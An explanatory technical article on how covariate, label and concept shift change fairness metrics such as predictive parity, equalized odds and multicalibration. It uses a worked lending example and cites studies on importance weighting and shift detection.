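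A lender whose score is close to the true risk can also estimate the PPV gap from application forms alone, before any new loan comes due, because the average score among a group's approved applicants estimates that group's PPV. If the score is never off by more than ε, each group's estimate is off by at most ε, and the estimated gap by at most 2ε. In the example, the average scores in the new city are 0.75 and 0.66, so the estimated gap is 0.09.

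### When predictive parity survives

If two groups have equal PPV in the source, they have equal PPV in the target exactly when both PPVs change by the same amount. Covariate shift changes both PPVs equally only in special cases.

If every accepted input has the same true risk, the spread r_max − r_min is zero and a change in inputs can't change PPV. The lender could arrange this by raising its cutoff to 0.7, so that it approved only people with long records. PPV would then be 90% for both groups in every city. But the lender would approve only 10% of group B in the new city instead of 50%, and 60% of the people it newly refused would have repaid. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) describes a family of classifiers like this, whose PPV in each group equals the group's highest score.

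A simulation by Mishler and Dalmasso happens to have the same property. Its predictor uses a single yes-or-no input, whether an applicant has a high income. Although 80% of one group and 60% of the other have high incomes, the predictive values start out equal because everyone with the same prediction has the same risk. Under the simulation's parameters, about 94% of high earners in each group become homeowners.

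Parity also holds under covariate shift if the inputs fully determine the label and the classifier makes no errors. Everyone with a positive prediction then has a true risk of 1, so PPV is 100% in every group. Avoiding false positives would be enough, since PPV covers only people with positive predictions.

A change in inputs alone can break predictive parity even when the inputs fully determine the labels, if the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the text of an email determines whether it is a scam. A filter flags every scam but also every newsletter, and scams make up 75% of the flagged mail of both older and younger users. If older users then sign up for more newsletters, until half of their flagged mail is newsletters, the filter's PPV for them falls to 50%. Fully determined labels make the spread of risk among accepted inputs as large as possible, because those inputs have risks of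 exactly 0 and 1.

A shift leaves a group's PPV unchanged if it multiplies the share of every accepted kind of applicant by the same factor. If group B's mix in the new city had been 30% recent defaults, 35% thin records and 35% long ones, the lender would have approved 700 of 1,000 people and 525 of them would have repaid, which is 75%, as before. Uneven changes can also cancel out when there are three or more accepted kinds. For example, PPV stays the same if equal numbers of people move from a risk of 0.75 to risks of 0.6 and 0.9.

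The 30/35/35 mix is also a warning against reasoning from the base rate, the share of a group with label 1. Group B's base rate would have risen from 47.5% to 58.5% while its PPV stayed at 75%. In the smooth risk distributions that Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted, PPV does rise with the base rate when the threshold and the predictive power of the score are held constant, but this depends on the shape of the distributions. There is also a well-known formula for PPV in terms of the base rate π, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR):

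PPV = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, apply the PPV formula to label shift within groups, where TPR and FPR stay fixed and only π changes. The formula is correct in any population, but under covariate shift TPR and FPR can change too, so the lender can't carry them over from the source population. Combining the source TPR of 79% and FPR of 24% with the new base rate of 58.5% gives a PPV of 82%, which is 7 points too high. Asiaee and Aryan also find that when base rates change under label shift, a classifier can satisfy predictive parity both before and after only if the ratio of TPR to FPR is the same in both groups or the base rates happen to change in a particular combination.

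Parity still holds, but at a lower PPV, if both groups end up with the same mix. If group A's applicants in the new city had also been 50/40/10, both PPVs would have been 66%. The lender would have lost more money, but equally on both groups.

However, this works only if the true risk at each input is the same in both groups. Suppose that group A still repays 60% of the time with thin records and 90% with long ones, but group B's rates are 70% and 80%. In the source, where half of approved applicants have thin records and half have long ones, both groups have a PPV of 75%. If both groups shift to 80% thin and 20% long, the PPV falls to 66% for group A and 72% for group B. This creates a 6-point gap, even though both groups' inputs changed in the same way and their repayment rates for each record length stayed the same.

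A fixed classifier's predictive parity does not change if only the sizes of the groups change. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* illustrates covariate shift with two areas, one of which has fewer female loan applicants. If the women who apply are alike in both areas, and so are the men, the PPV for each sex is the same in both areas. Chen and colleagues state that, for a broad class of measures that ignore group size, a fixed classifier's disparity changes only if the distribution of inputs and labels changes inside some group.

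A lender can also impose parity by treating the groups differently. In the new city, it could approve everyone in group B with a long record and a random quarter of those with thin records. Out of 1,000 group B applicants, it would approve 100 of each kind, and 150 of these 200 (75%) would repay. But it would refuse 300 people with thin records, 180 of whom would have repaid. The false omission rate in group B would rise from 20% to 35%, while group A's stayed at 20%. Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that finds the best rule with both rates equal across groups, using only calibrated scores and group membership.

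Any such rule is set for one particular mix of applicants. If group B's applicants went back to the old 50/25/25 mix and the lender kept approving a quarter of those with thin records, group B's PPV would be 84% against group A's 75%. The lender would have to recalculate the rule whenever the mix changed, but could do so from the scores without waiting for repayments.

### What retraining does

So far the classifier has stayed the same. Suppose the lender now retrains it for the new city. The lender has no repayment data from there yet, so it reweights its old loans to match the new applicants.

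If the model can represent the true risks and there is plenty of data, the retrained model gives the same scores, because a thin record means a 60% chance of repayment in either city. The lender approves the same kinds of people, and the gap is still 9 points. This is an instance of Shimodaira's result for correctly specified models, which *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) restates. Ge and colleagues add that their guarantee for the weighted fit requires a limit on how much more common an input is in the target than in the source, while the unweighted fit doesn't.

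Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that if group membership adds nothing to the prediction, a model trained only on white men would, with enough examples, learn the right risks for everybody. They note that a representative sample is still useful because it ensures that every kind of input appears and lets the modeller check whether the model carries over to other groups. So a gap like the lender's doesn't mean that the training data contained too few people from group B, and collecting more of them wouldn't close it. Pfohl and colleagues find that even optimal prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance across groups under any of the types of shift they consider.

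Retraining matters more if the model is misspecified, because importance weighting then changes the fit, sometimes drastically according to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). The new fit changes which people the lender approves, and that can create a gap in predictive parity that the old classifier didn't have.

Suppose the online lender's model can only set an income cutoff, and its customers repay 80% of the time if their income is low, 30% if it is middling and 90% if it is high. Group A is mostly students, with 60% low incomes, 10% middling and 30% high. In group B the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. When group A makes up a tenth of applicants, the most accurate cutoff approves only high incomes, and PPV is 90% in both groups. Then group A grows to half of applicants, and nothing else changes. If the lender keeps its cutoff, PPV stays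 at 90% in both groups. If it retrains with the right weights, the most accurate policy is to approve everybody, which raises accuracy from 60.5% to 71.5% but lowers PPV to 78% in group A and 65% in group B.

Retraining made the lender's classifier more accurate but opened a 13-point gap in predictive parity. The change in group sizes was enough to cause this, even though it can't affect the predictive parity of a fixed classifier. A flexible model would have avoided the trade-off here, because it would reject only middle-income applicants whatever the group sizes.

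With limited data, a model may also estimate a small group's risks badly even if it has the right form. Pfohl and colleagues saw signs of this when they used US census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Among people whose race was recorded as "Other", incomes didn't match the model's scores as they did for other groups. Adding race as an input didn't solve the problem, but fitting a separate model for each group did. They suggest the cause may be the small number of people in this category.

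Retraining can't help with inputs missing from the source data. Suppose the lender had never had a group B applicant with a long record. It could assume that such applicants repay 90% of the time, as they do in group A, which would be right if risk didn't depend on the group. If they actually repaid 70% of the time, the lender would still approve them and expect a PPV of 66% in the new city, but would get 62%.

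## Which other fairness metrics change when only the inputs change?

Nearly all other fairness metrics can change when only the inputs change, but they don't change together. When the lender opened in its new city, group B's PPV fell from 75% to 66% while its approval rate stayed at 50%.

### Three sums behind the metrics

All the metrics that depend on yes-or-no decisions follow from three numbers for each group:

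a = Σ P(x) · h(x), the share of the group that the lender approves

π = Σ P(x) · r(x), the base rate

c = Σ P(x) · h(x) · r(x), the share whom the lender approves and who repay

The lender decides correctly when it approves someone who repays (a share c) or refuses someone who would have defaulted (a share 1 − a − π + c). So

accuracy = 1 − a − π + 2c

PPV = c / a

true positive rate = c / π

false positive rate = (a − c) / (1 − π)

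negative predictive value = (1 − a − π + c) / (1 − a)

Covariate shift changes P(x) but not h(x) or r(x). In the new city, 15% of group B has a thin record (60% repay) instead of a long one (90% repay). This lowers both π and c by 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. It doesn't change a, because the lender approves people with either kind of record. The table gives the results for that city and for the other mix from the last section, with 30% recent defaults, 35% thin records and 35% long ones.

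| Group B | Source (50/25/25) | New city (50/40/10) | Other city (30/35/35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 73% | 76.5% |
| True positive rate | 78.9% | 76.7% | 89.7% |
| False positive rate | 23.8% | 29.8% | 42.2% |
| PPV | 75% | 66% | 75% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If group A keeps the source mix everywhere, the first column also describes group A, and the gap between the groups is the difference between the columns.

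The positive prediction rate is a, the share of people on the approved side of the threshold, and it doesn't depend on true risk. That share didn't change in the new city, so demographic parity held there, but predictive parity failed. In the other city, demographic parity failed and predictive parity held.

Accuracy fell by 4.5 points in the new city because c and π both fell by 4.5 points, and the formula adds c twice but subtracts π only once. The true positive rate, c/π, also fell, because a drop of 0.045 is 12% of the original c (0.375) but only 9.5% of the original π (0.475).

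The true positive rate can change even when the lender treats each kind of applicant exactly as before, because it is an average over repayers, and the mix of repayers changed. The lender refuses applicants with a recent default, who made up 21% of group B's repayers in the source and 23% in the new city. The false positive rate is the same kind of average over defaulters. The lender now approves more of them, since applicants with thin records default more often than those with long ones. Equalized odds held in the source but fails in both cities.

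The negative predictive value didn't change because the lender refuses only one kind of applicant, and 80% of those applicants default wherever they live. If it refused several kinds with different default rates, a change in their mix would change this metric too.

These metrics constrain each other. The people who would repay are either approved or refused, so

π = a · PPV + (1 − a) · (1 − negative predictive value)

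If a shift changes a group's base rate, at least one of the group's approval rate, PPV and negative predictive value must also change. A perfect classifier, for example, has 100% accuracy and 100% PPV in every population, but its approval rate equals the base rate, so a change in inputs can still break demographic parity.

### How far approval rates can move

The last section mentioned a bound on demographic parity by Chen and colleagues, which is loosest when a classifier approves half of a group. It starts from an exact formula. Let ω(x) be the importance weight of inputs x (target share over source share). For each group,

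approval rate in target − approval rate in source = Cov(ω(X), h(X))

The covariance is taken over the source population. It is positive if the kinds of people who become more common are mostly ones the lender approves. In the new city, group B's weights are 1 for people with recent defaults, 1.6 for those with thin records (whose share rises from 0.25 to 0.40), and 0.4 for those with long records. The average weight is 1 among both the approved and the refused, so the covariance is zero.

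A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For a yes-or-no decision with approval rate a, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)). Applying this to both groups gives the bound:

gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ √( a_g (1 − a_g) · Var(ω_g) )

The sum has one term for each group g. For group B in the new city, the variance of the weights is 0.18, so the bound is √(0.25 × 0.18), or about 21 points, but the real gap is zero. In the other city, the weights are 0.6, 1.4 and 1.4, with a variance of 0.16, and the bound and the real gap are both exactly 20 points.

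The bound is exact in the second case because the weights there depend only on whether the lender approves someone. It is loose in the first because the variance includes every change in inputs, even changes that don't affect the decision. The bound also adds the two groups' terms as if their approval rates always moved in opposite directions. If group A had also shifted to 30/35/35, the bound would have been 40 points and the gap zero.

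Chen and colleagues also apply the bound to a shift that the classifier itself causes. Each person has a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people just below the cutoff try to raise theirs. The improvement is real, so someone who reaches a higher value becomes as good a risk as others who have it. If only people within 0.1 of a cutoff of 0.5 try, and those closest to it succeed most often, the group's approval rate rises by 5 points. The bound allows 13. (The formula that the paper prints for this case lacks the square root. It would allow only 1.7 points, less than the actual rise.)

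They found no comparably simple limit for the true positive rate, because the mix of inputs affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Their limit treats input distributions as vectors and bounds the ratio using the angles between them, and they concede that the formula is hard to interpret. Without a cap on the size of the shift, there is no useful limit. For example, in a city where every group B applicant had a recent default, the group's true positive rate would be zero.

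### Calibration of fine and coarse scores

A Bayes-optimal score stays calibrated under covariate shift. Everyone with a score of 0.6 has a true risk of 0.6, so 60% of them repay however many of them apply. This requires the score to use everything that the true risk depends on, including group membership if it matters. The lender's score is Bayes-optimal, so it was still calibrated for group B in the new city, even though the group's PPV had dropped by 9 points.

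The coarser score from the last section gives 0.75 to both thin and long records. It loses its calibration for group B, where only 66% of applicants with that score repay.

The share of people with score s who repay is an average of their true risks:

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = Σ P(x) · r(x) / Σ P(x), with both sums over the inputs that get score s

This is the PPV formula with "people who got score s" in place of "people the lender approved". So PPV behaves like the calibration of a score with only two values, yes and no.

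Real scores usually fall between the lender's fine score and the coarse one. A model may give 0.7 to some people whose true risk is 0.5 and to others whose true risk is 0.9. If these errors cancel in the source data, a calibration check there won't detect them, but they will show up after any shift that makes one kind of person more common relative to the other.

### Multicalibration

A stronger test looks for errors that cancel. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 under the name multicalibration. It requires a score to be calibrated within every one of a large collection of overlapping groups, such as young people, renters and young renters. Later work replaced groups with weights, so that people can count more or less instead of being simply in or out. A score is multicalibrated for a class of weight functions u if, for each u in the class and at each score value,

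E[ u(X) · (Y − score(X)) | score(X) ] = 0

With u = 1 for everybody, this is ordinary calibration.

Weights are also how one population turns into another, which is why a tool from fairness research is useful for covariate shift. Take u to be the weights ω that turn group B's source applicants into its applicants in the new city. Among people with the coarse score of 0.75, half have thin records and half have long ones, so the expression equals

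0.5 × 1.6 × (0.60 − 0.75) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.75) = −0.12 + 0.03 = −0.09

The coarse score fails the test by 9 points, the same as its error in the new city. The lender could have run this test on its old loans. If the class had included these weights, or just the group of people with thin records, the lender would have had to score the two kinds of applicant differently.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) turned this link into a method in *Universal adaptability*. The usual approach, propensity score weighting, is a form of importance weighting that needs new weights for every target. They instead fit one prediction function to source data and correct it until it passes the test for a whole class of weights. They prove that its estimate of the average outcome in any target is nearly as good as propensity weighting's, provided that the class covers the weights for that target. The method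 requires only multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that does not require errors to average out at each score value, so it can estimate a population's average outcome without making every score right.

They tested the method on two American health surveys, with 20,050 adults in the source and 19,738 in the target, to estimate the share of the target who died within 15 years. The two samples were very different. For example, 43% of the source was white, compared with 76% of the target. Mortality was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target, so copying the source figure would give an error of 10.1 points. Propensity weighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to 1.1, and the same forest after correction to 0.5. The correction also reduced the forest's error in 11 of 12 subgroups by age, sex and race, but increased it from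 0.5 to 2.2 points for people aged 75 and over.

The method depends on choosing a suitable class of weights. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts of increasing strength in polling data on who had voted in 2014. A version that searched for errors with decision trees did well when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but had considerable error when the shift followed a smoother, logistic formula. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) prove a more general version of the theorem, in which the guarantee weakens as the class gets worse at approximating the weights for the target. In their simulations, trees corrected errors on irregularly shaped subgroups and shifts much better than simple linear corrections did. They suggest trees as the safer default when the type of shift is unknown.

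Changing the model class does not help if the relevant input is missing. When Ye and Li hid group membership from both the model and the correction step, the average bias within groups barely improved, even with trees. They also found that a random forest could be more accurate than a linear model overall and still have larger errors for particular groups, so the test is needed even when accuracy is good.

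Kim and colleagues say that multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, since perfect predictions are always multicalibrated. Ye and Li found that, in practice, splitting limited data into many groups and score ranges improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall error. These findings are compatible, because the added error comes from estimating many corrections from few cases each.

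*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with a rich enough class, a multicalibrated score comes close to being the best possible score in every target that covariate shift can produce. But for a score with ten possible values, the theorem guarantees a squared error within 0.03 of the best only if the mean squared calibration error is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and no lender has enough loans to check that.

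Multicalibration doesn't restore predictive parity. Wu and colleagues note that the Bayes-optimal score is always multicalibrated when the weights depend only on inputs, and the lender's Bayes-optimal score had a 9-point PPV gap in the new city. Multicalibration does help with forecasting that gap from average scores, as in the last section, because the forecast then works even for a score that isn't close to the true risk, provided the multicalibration class covers the shift within each group.

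The guarantee also doesn't cover concept shift, because weights on inputs can't reproduce a change in r(x). Wu and colleagues therefore let the weights depend on the label as well, but some classes of these weights are impossible to satisfy. With a weight equal to Y, for instance, the score would have to predict every outcome exactly.

### Label shift

Under label shift the pattern is almost the opposite. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups have a disease, and a test flags 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Then the share of patients with the disease falls to 30% in one group, but the disease still causes the same symptoms. Out of 1,000 patients in that group, the test flags 240 of the 300 who are ill and 140 of the 700 who aren't. PPV falls from 80% to 240/380 = 63%, while the other group's stays at 80%.

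Equalized odds survives. The true positive rate is an average over people who are ill, and their mix of symptoms hasn't changed. The same applies to the false positive rate and people who are well. Asiaee and Aryan prove this for any thresholded score when label shift happens separately within each group, and Chen and colleagues make the same observation. The approval rate, here the share of patients flagged, follows a straight line:

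a = FPR + π · (TPR − FPR)

The group's selection rate falls from 50% to 38%, which opens a 12-point gap in demographic parity. A perfect test would have opened a 20-point gap, equal to the full change in the base rate. Chen and colleagues point out this trade-off, in which label shift can disturb demographic parity more when a classifier separates the two labels better. Asiaee and Aryan add that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after the shift only if the groups' base rates change in one particular ratio.

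Accuracy stays at 80% in this example only because the test is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients. If it were more accurate on healthy patients, overall accuracy would rise as the disease became rarer.

Label shift also makes a Bayes-optimal score wrong. A patient who scored 0.8 when half the group was ill now has a 63% chance of illness. Asiaee and Aryan use a standard correction for this, applied group by group:

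new score = w₁ · s / (w₁ · s + w₀ · (1 − s))

Here s is the old score, w₁ is the new share of ill patients divided by the old share (0.3/0.5 = 0.6), and w₀ is the same ratio for healthy patients (0.7/0.5 = 1.4).

The clinic can find the new base rate without diagnosing anyone. The test flags 38% of the group, so solving the straight-line formula gives π = (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 30%. The clinic can then calculate the PPV.

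This shortcut fails if the shift is a covariate shift. The lender still approves 50% of group B in the new city, so the formula would return the old base rate of 47.5% and the old PPV of 75%, but the true figures are 43% and 66%. The score correction also fails, because a lender that learned of the fall in the base rate and applied the correction would lower the score for thin records from 0.60 to 0.56, although 60% of these applicants still repay.

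Asiaee and Aryan checked their formulas on simulated data. As they varied the base rates of two groups, the equalized odds gap (the true positive rate gap plus the false positive rate gap) stayed at about 0.03, while the demographic parity gap went from almost zero to over 0.2. They also ran a case where the groups swapped base rates, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, and then reset each group's threshold to repair demographic parity:

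| | Original thresholds | Reset thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.7% | 81.0% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.106 | 0.020 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.029 | 0.152 |
| PPV gap | 0.144 | 0.229 |

In these simulations, repairing one metric made the other two worse. The simulations satisfy label shift by construction, so they check the algebra but can't show how often real populations shift this way.

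### A test on census records

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real shifts in 1,599,229 records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They trained linear classifiers to use ten features, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The groups were men and women, and the classifiers used many pairs of thresholds for the two groups. They then applied each classifier to data from another state in the same year, or went from 2014 to 2018 data in the same state.

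Chen and colleagues first used a statistical test to score how far each variable had shifted. Between states, race scored 0.255, and hours worked, sex and type of employer scored around 0.03, against 0.0001 for the label. They therefore treated moves between states as approximate covariate shift. Between years, the label scored 0.1 and every input less than 0.01, so they treated this as approximate label shift.

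Between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some pairs of thresholds. This fits the lender's example, where the bound allowed a gap of 21 points but the actual gap was zero. The bound on the true positive rate gap did better. It never fell below the actual gap, and it was tighter for more accurate classifiers. Between years, the label shift bound on demographic parity also overestimated the change, but by less than a factor of ten.

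Neither assumption held exactly, and the one about years is open to doubt. If wages rose between 2014 and 2018, more people with the same job, education and hours would have crossed a fixed $50,000 threshold. That would be concept shift, and it could also have given the label a high score.

### Metrics against types of shift

The table below is for a fixed classifier within one group. The concept shift column holds the mix of inputs constant to isolate each effect. A gap between two groups changes unless both groups' values move by the same amount.

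| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate | Changes if the share of approved kinds changes | Changes if the classifier is better than chance | Stays the same |
| Accuracy | Can change | Can change, unless the classifier is equally accurate on both labels | Can change |
| True and false positive rates | Can change | Stay the same | Can change |
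| PPV | Can change if approved people differ in true risk | Changes, unless the classifier makes no false positives | Can change |
| Negative predictive value | Can change if refused people differ in true risk | Changes, unless the classifier makes no false negatives | Can change |
| Calibration of a Bayes-optimal score | Survives | Fails, unless every score is 0 or 1 | Can fail |
| Calibration of a coarser score | Can fail | Fails, unless every score is 0 or 1 | Can fail |
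| Multicalibration | Survives if the class covers the shift | Fails, unless every score is 0 or 1 | Can fail |

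## How can covariate shift be told apart from concept shift?

To tell covariate shift from concept shift, the lender has to check whether people with the same inputs still repay as often as before, which requires outcomes from the target population. Comparing accuracy and PPV by subgroup isn't enough, because the two shifts can change those figures by the same amount.

### Two branches with the same confusion matrix

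In the lender's new city, more of group B's applicants had thin credit records and fewer had long ones. Suppose the lender also has a branch in a mill town, where group B's applicants have the same mix of records as in the source. But the mill has closed, and people with thin records now repay 42% of the time instead of 60%. This is a concept shift, because the mix of records is the same but people with thin records have become less likely to repay. The classifier hasn't changed, so it still approves everyone with a thin or long record.

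| Group B | Source | New city (covariate shift) | Mill town (concept shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default / thin / long record | 50 / 25 / 25% | 50 / 40 / 10% | 50 / 25 / 25% |
| True risk of each kind | 20 / 60 / 90% | 20 / 60 / 90% | 20 / 42 / 90% |
| Approved and repaid | 37.5% | 33% | 33% |
| Approved and defaulted | 12.5% | 17% | 17% |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 40% | 40% | 40% |
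| PPV | 75% | 66% | 66% |

The two branches have the same confusion matrix, so every metric derived from it is also the same, including accuracy (73%) and both error rates. If group A keeps its source figures, the PPV gap is 9 points in both branches. An auditor with only these subgroup metrics couldn't tell which shift had occurred.

The lender should nevertheless respond differently in the two places. In the new city, its scores are still right for every kind of applicant, and its rule is still the most accurate one. In the mill town, its score of 0.60 for thin records is 18 points too high, because only 42% of these applicants repay. That is below the cutoff of 0.5, so refusing them would raise accuracy from 73% to 77%. The lender could do this by correcting the score, or by keeping the old scores and raising the cutoff to 0.7. Refusing thin records in the new city would lower accuracy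 from 73% to 65%, because the lender would turn away 400 more of every 1,000 applicants, and 240 of those would have repaid.

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose an alarm that goes off only when the error grows by more than a tolerated amount. It compares an upper limit on the source error with a lower limit on the target error, and updates the target limit as outcomes come in. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points in both of the lender's branches, so this alarm would respond the same way to both. That is reasonable for an alarm, but the lender would still have to identify the type of shift before deciding what to do.

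### Predicting PPV with importance weights

If the shift is a covariate shift, the lender can work out its new PPV from old loans and new application forms. It needs three steps:

1. For each kind of applicant, divide the share in the target by the share in the source. For group B in the new city this gives the weights from the last section, which are 1 for recent defaults, 1.6 for thin records and 0.4 for long ones.
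2. Count each old loan as many times as its weight. Out of 1,000 source applicants, the 250 with thin records count as 400, and the 150 of them who repaid count as 240. The 250 with long records count as 100, and the 225 who repaid count as 90.
3. Calculate the PPV from the weighted counts. It is (240 + 90)/(400 + 100) = 66%, which is correct.

The method works because multiplying each input's source share by its weight gives its target share, and the repayment rate at each input is the same as in the old loans.

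In the mill town, the mix of applicants hasn't changed, so all the weights are 1 and the predicted PPV stays at 75%. The true PPV is 66%. Weighting assumes that the old repayment rates still hold, and the application forms contain no evidence against this.

A branch could also have both shifts at once, with the new city's applicants and the mill town's repayment rates. Weighting would predict a PPV of 66%, but the actual PPV would be (0.40 × 0.42 + 0.10 × 0.90)/0.50 = 51.6%. The change in applicants explains the first 9 points of the drop, and the change in repayment explains the remaining 14.4. A lender with some outcomes from the target can therefore compare the PPV they show with the weighted prediction to see how much concept shift has lowered it. The DISDE method builds on a related comparison.

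With only three kinds of applicant, the lender can find the weights by counting. With twenty inputs, it has to estimate them. The usual trick is to pool source and target forms and train a model to predict where each form came from. If p(x) is the predicted probability that a form with inputs x came from the source, the weight is

w(x) = (1 − p(x))/p(x) × (number of source forms)/(number of target forms)

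Suppose the lender pools 2,000 source forms and 1,000 forms from the new city. The pool has 500 thin records from the source and 400 from the city, so the odds that a thin record came from the city are 0.8. Multiplying by 2, because there are twice as many source forms, gives 1.6, as before.

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that weighted estimates approach the true target performance only if the weight model is correct, and that even then they are less precise than they could be. To estimate PPV and the true and false positive rates, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance*, use the weighted source cases to recalibrate the original prediction model's score, then apply the recalibrated score to all the unlabelled target cases. Their estimates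 approach the true values if either the weight model or the original prediction model has the right form.

In simulations with ten inputs, Wang and colleagues found noticeable bias in the plain source estimates and in ordinary weighted estimates that used a wrong weight model, but little bias in their own estimates. For their method, 200 labelled source cases were about as useful as 120 to 200 new target labels when source and target differed mildly or moderately, but only 100 to 150 when they differed strongly.

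They also tried the method on hospital records, using a classifier that identified patients with rheumatoid arthritis. They trained it on 267 patients from a 2009 dataset whose charts a specialist had reviewed. They estimated its performance on records from 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2017, and compared the estimates with true diagnoses for 100 to 200 patients from each year. The classifier's performance had drifted from its 2009 level, especially in 2015 and 2017, and the method's estimates were close to those based on true diagnoses.

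This may not have been covariate shift alone. Around 2015 and 2016 the hospitals changed their record software and moved to a new version of the standard diagnosis codes. If the same entry meant something different afterward, there was also some concept shift, which the method assumes did not occur. With so few checked patients per year, a modest error from this would be hard to detect.

### When covariate shift holds by design

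*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) uses similar weights to estimate a classifier's error rates on people with no labels. It also adds a correction based on a machine learning model's predictions of the missing labels. The correction can make the estimate more precise and, with enough data, never makes it less precise, however bad the predictions are.

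Their two main conditions are useful here. The first, a form of overlap, is that every kind of person must have some chance of getting a label and some chance of not getting one. The second is that, among people with the same inputs, whether someone has a label must not depend on what the label would be. This second condition is covariate shift, with the labelled people as the source and the unlabelled people as the target.

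One of their examples is a social media company that checks comments by hand only for selected accounts, such as those with many followers. If the number of followers is among the recorded inputs, the condition holds, because the company used that input to choose which comments to check. The condition would fail if staff mostly checked comments that other users had complained about and nobody recorded the complaints, because a comment with a complaint is more likely to be offensive than another comment that looks the same in the data.

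An organisation that uses only recorded inputs to decide whose outcomes to collect doesn't need to test for covariate shift between the people it checked and the people it didn't. The lender can't rely on this because it didn't choose who would apply in the mill town.

### Why inputs alone can't reveal a concept shift

Many monitoring tools check only inputs, since outcomes are slow and expensive to collect. But the mill town's application forms have the same distribution as the source's, so no calculation on the forms alone could detect the concept shift there.

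In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) show experimentally how much damage can go undetected. They built a detector for neural networks that are already trained on millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table immediately. The detector briefly retrains part of the network to contradict the network's original predictions on the new cases while still predicting some labelled old cases correctly. These aims conflict much less when the new cases differ from the old ones, so the detector treats easy retraining as a warning.

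Nguyen and colleagues created a pure concept shift by swapping the labels of the test cases and leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points on ten datasets. They scored the detector by how well it told shifted batches from unshifted ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On nine of the ten datasets, its score was within 0.03 of its score with no shift. On the tenth, a dataset on forest types, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.79. They attribute this to their sampling procedure, which had slightly changed the inputs too.

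They then changed the proportions of the labels instead, which barely affected accuracy. The method easily detected this change on seven of the ten datasets, with scores of 0.92 or more, because changing the mix of labels usually changes the mix of inputs.

Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. In a separate comparison on census income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of 15 existing detection methods gave an alarm almost every time. The new detector gave no alarm there, though it gave many false alarms on some other datasets. In the lender's case, an input monitor would flag the new city, where the scores are still right, but not the mill town, where they are wrong.

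### Tests that use target outcomes

The direct test is to compare repayment rates before and after the shift for people with the same inputs. In the mill town, the lender needs outcomes only for thin-record borrowers. If it knows their old repayment rate of 60% accurately, outcomes for about 60 of them would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 42%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

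The lender has to wait for the loans to come due, and it doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. If people with recent defaults started repaying 55% of the time instead of 20%, the lender should begin approving them, but it would keep refusing them and wouldn't discover the change unless it lent to a few of them as an experiment.

With many inputs, few people have exactly the same ones, so a test has to rely on models. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure shifts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, which is zero if they are the same. The total splits into two parts:

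KL(inputs and labels) = KL(inputs) + KL(labels given inputs)

The total divergence is 0.096 for the new city, all of it in the first part, and 0.016 for the mill town, all of it in the second. The split identifies both shifts correctly. But the size of a divergence is a poor guide to harm, because the new city's total is about six times the mill town's even though both shifts lowered the lender's accuracy and PPV by the same amount.

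To decide whether the second part is really above zero, they fit a model of the label given the inputs, use it to draw simulated labels for the target cases, and repeat this many times. If the divergence in the real data is larger than in nearly all the simulations, they infer concept shift. How often this test gives false alarms depends on how good the fitted model is. Their tests for the other types of shift don't have this weakness.

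Maia Polo and colleagues tried their method on credit records for a million Brazilians, from August 2019 to May 2020. They used five inputs, such as past punctuality with card bills, to predict whether someone would fall behind on a debt in the next three months. The inputs drifted from their starting distribution throughout the period. From February 2020, when the three-month window began to include the pandemic, a growing share of the total shift came from the labels. The researchers suggest that relief measures, such as longer payment periods and lower interest rates, were responsible. This would be a case of concept shift, since people with the same credit history would have become more or less likely to pay late.

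A second experiment used one set of handwritten digits (MNIST) as the source and mixed in up to 50% of another set (USPS) to make the targets. The tests found a shift in the inputs but no clear sign of one in the labels given the inputs. A classifier trained on MNIST with importance weights then beat an unweighted one on the mixtures. But the tests had only about 300 images from each mixture, with 256 inputs per image, so they could easily have missed a small concept shift. The results therefore don't prove that the shift was purely covariate.

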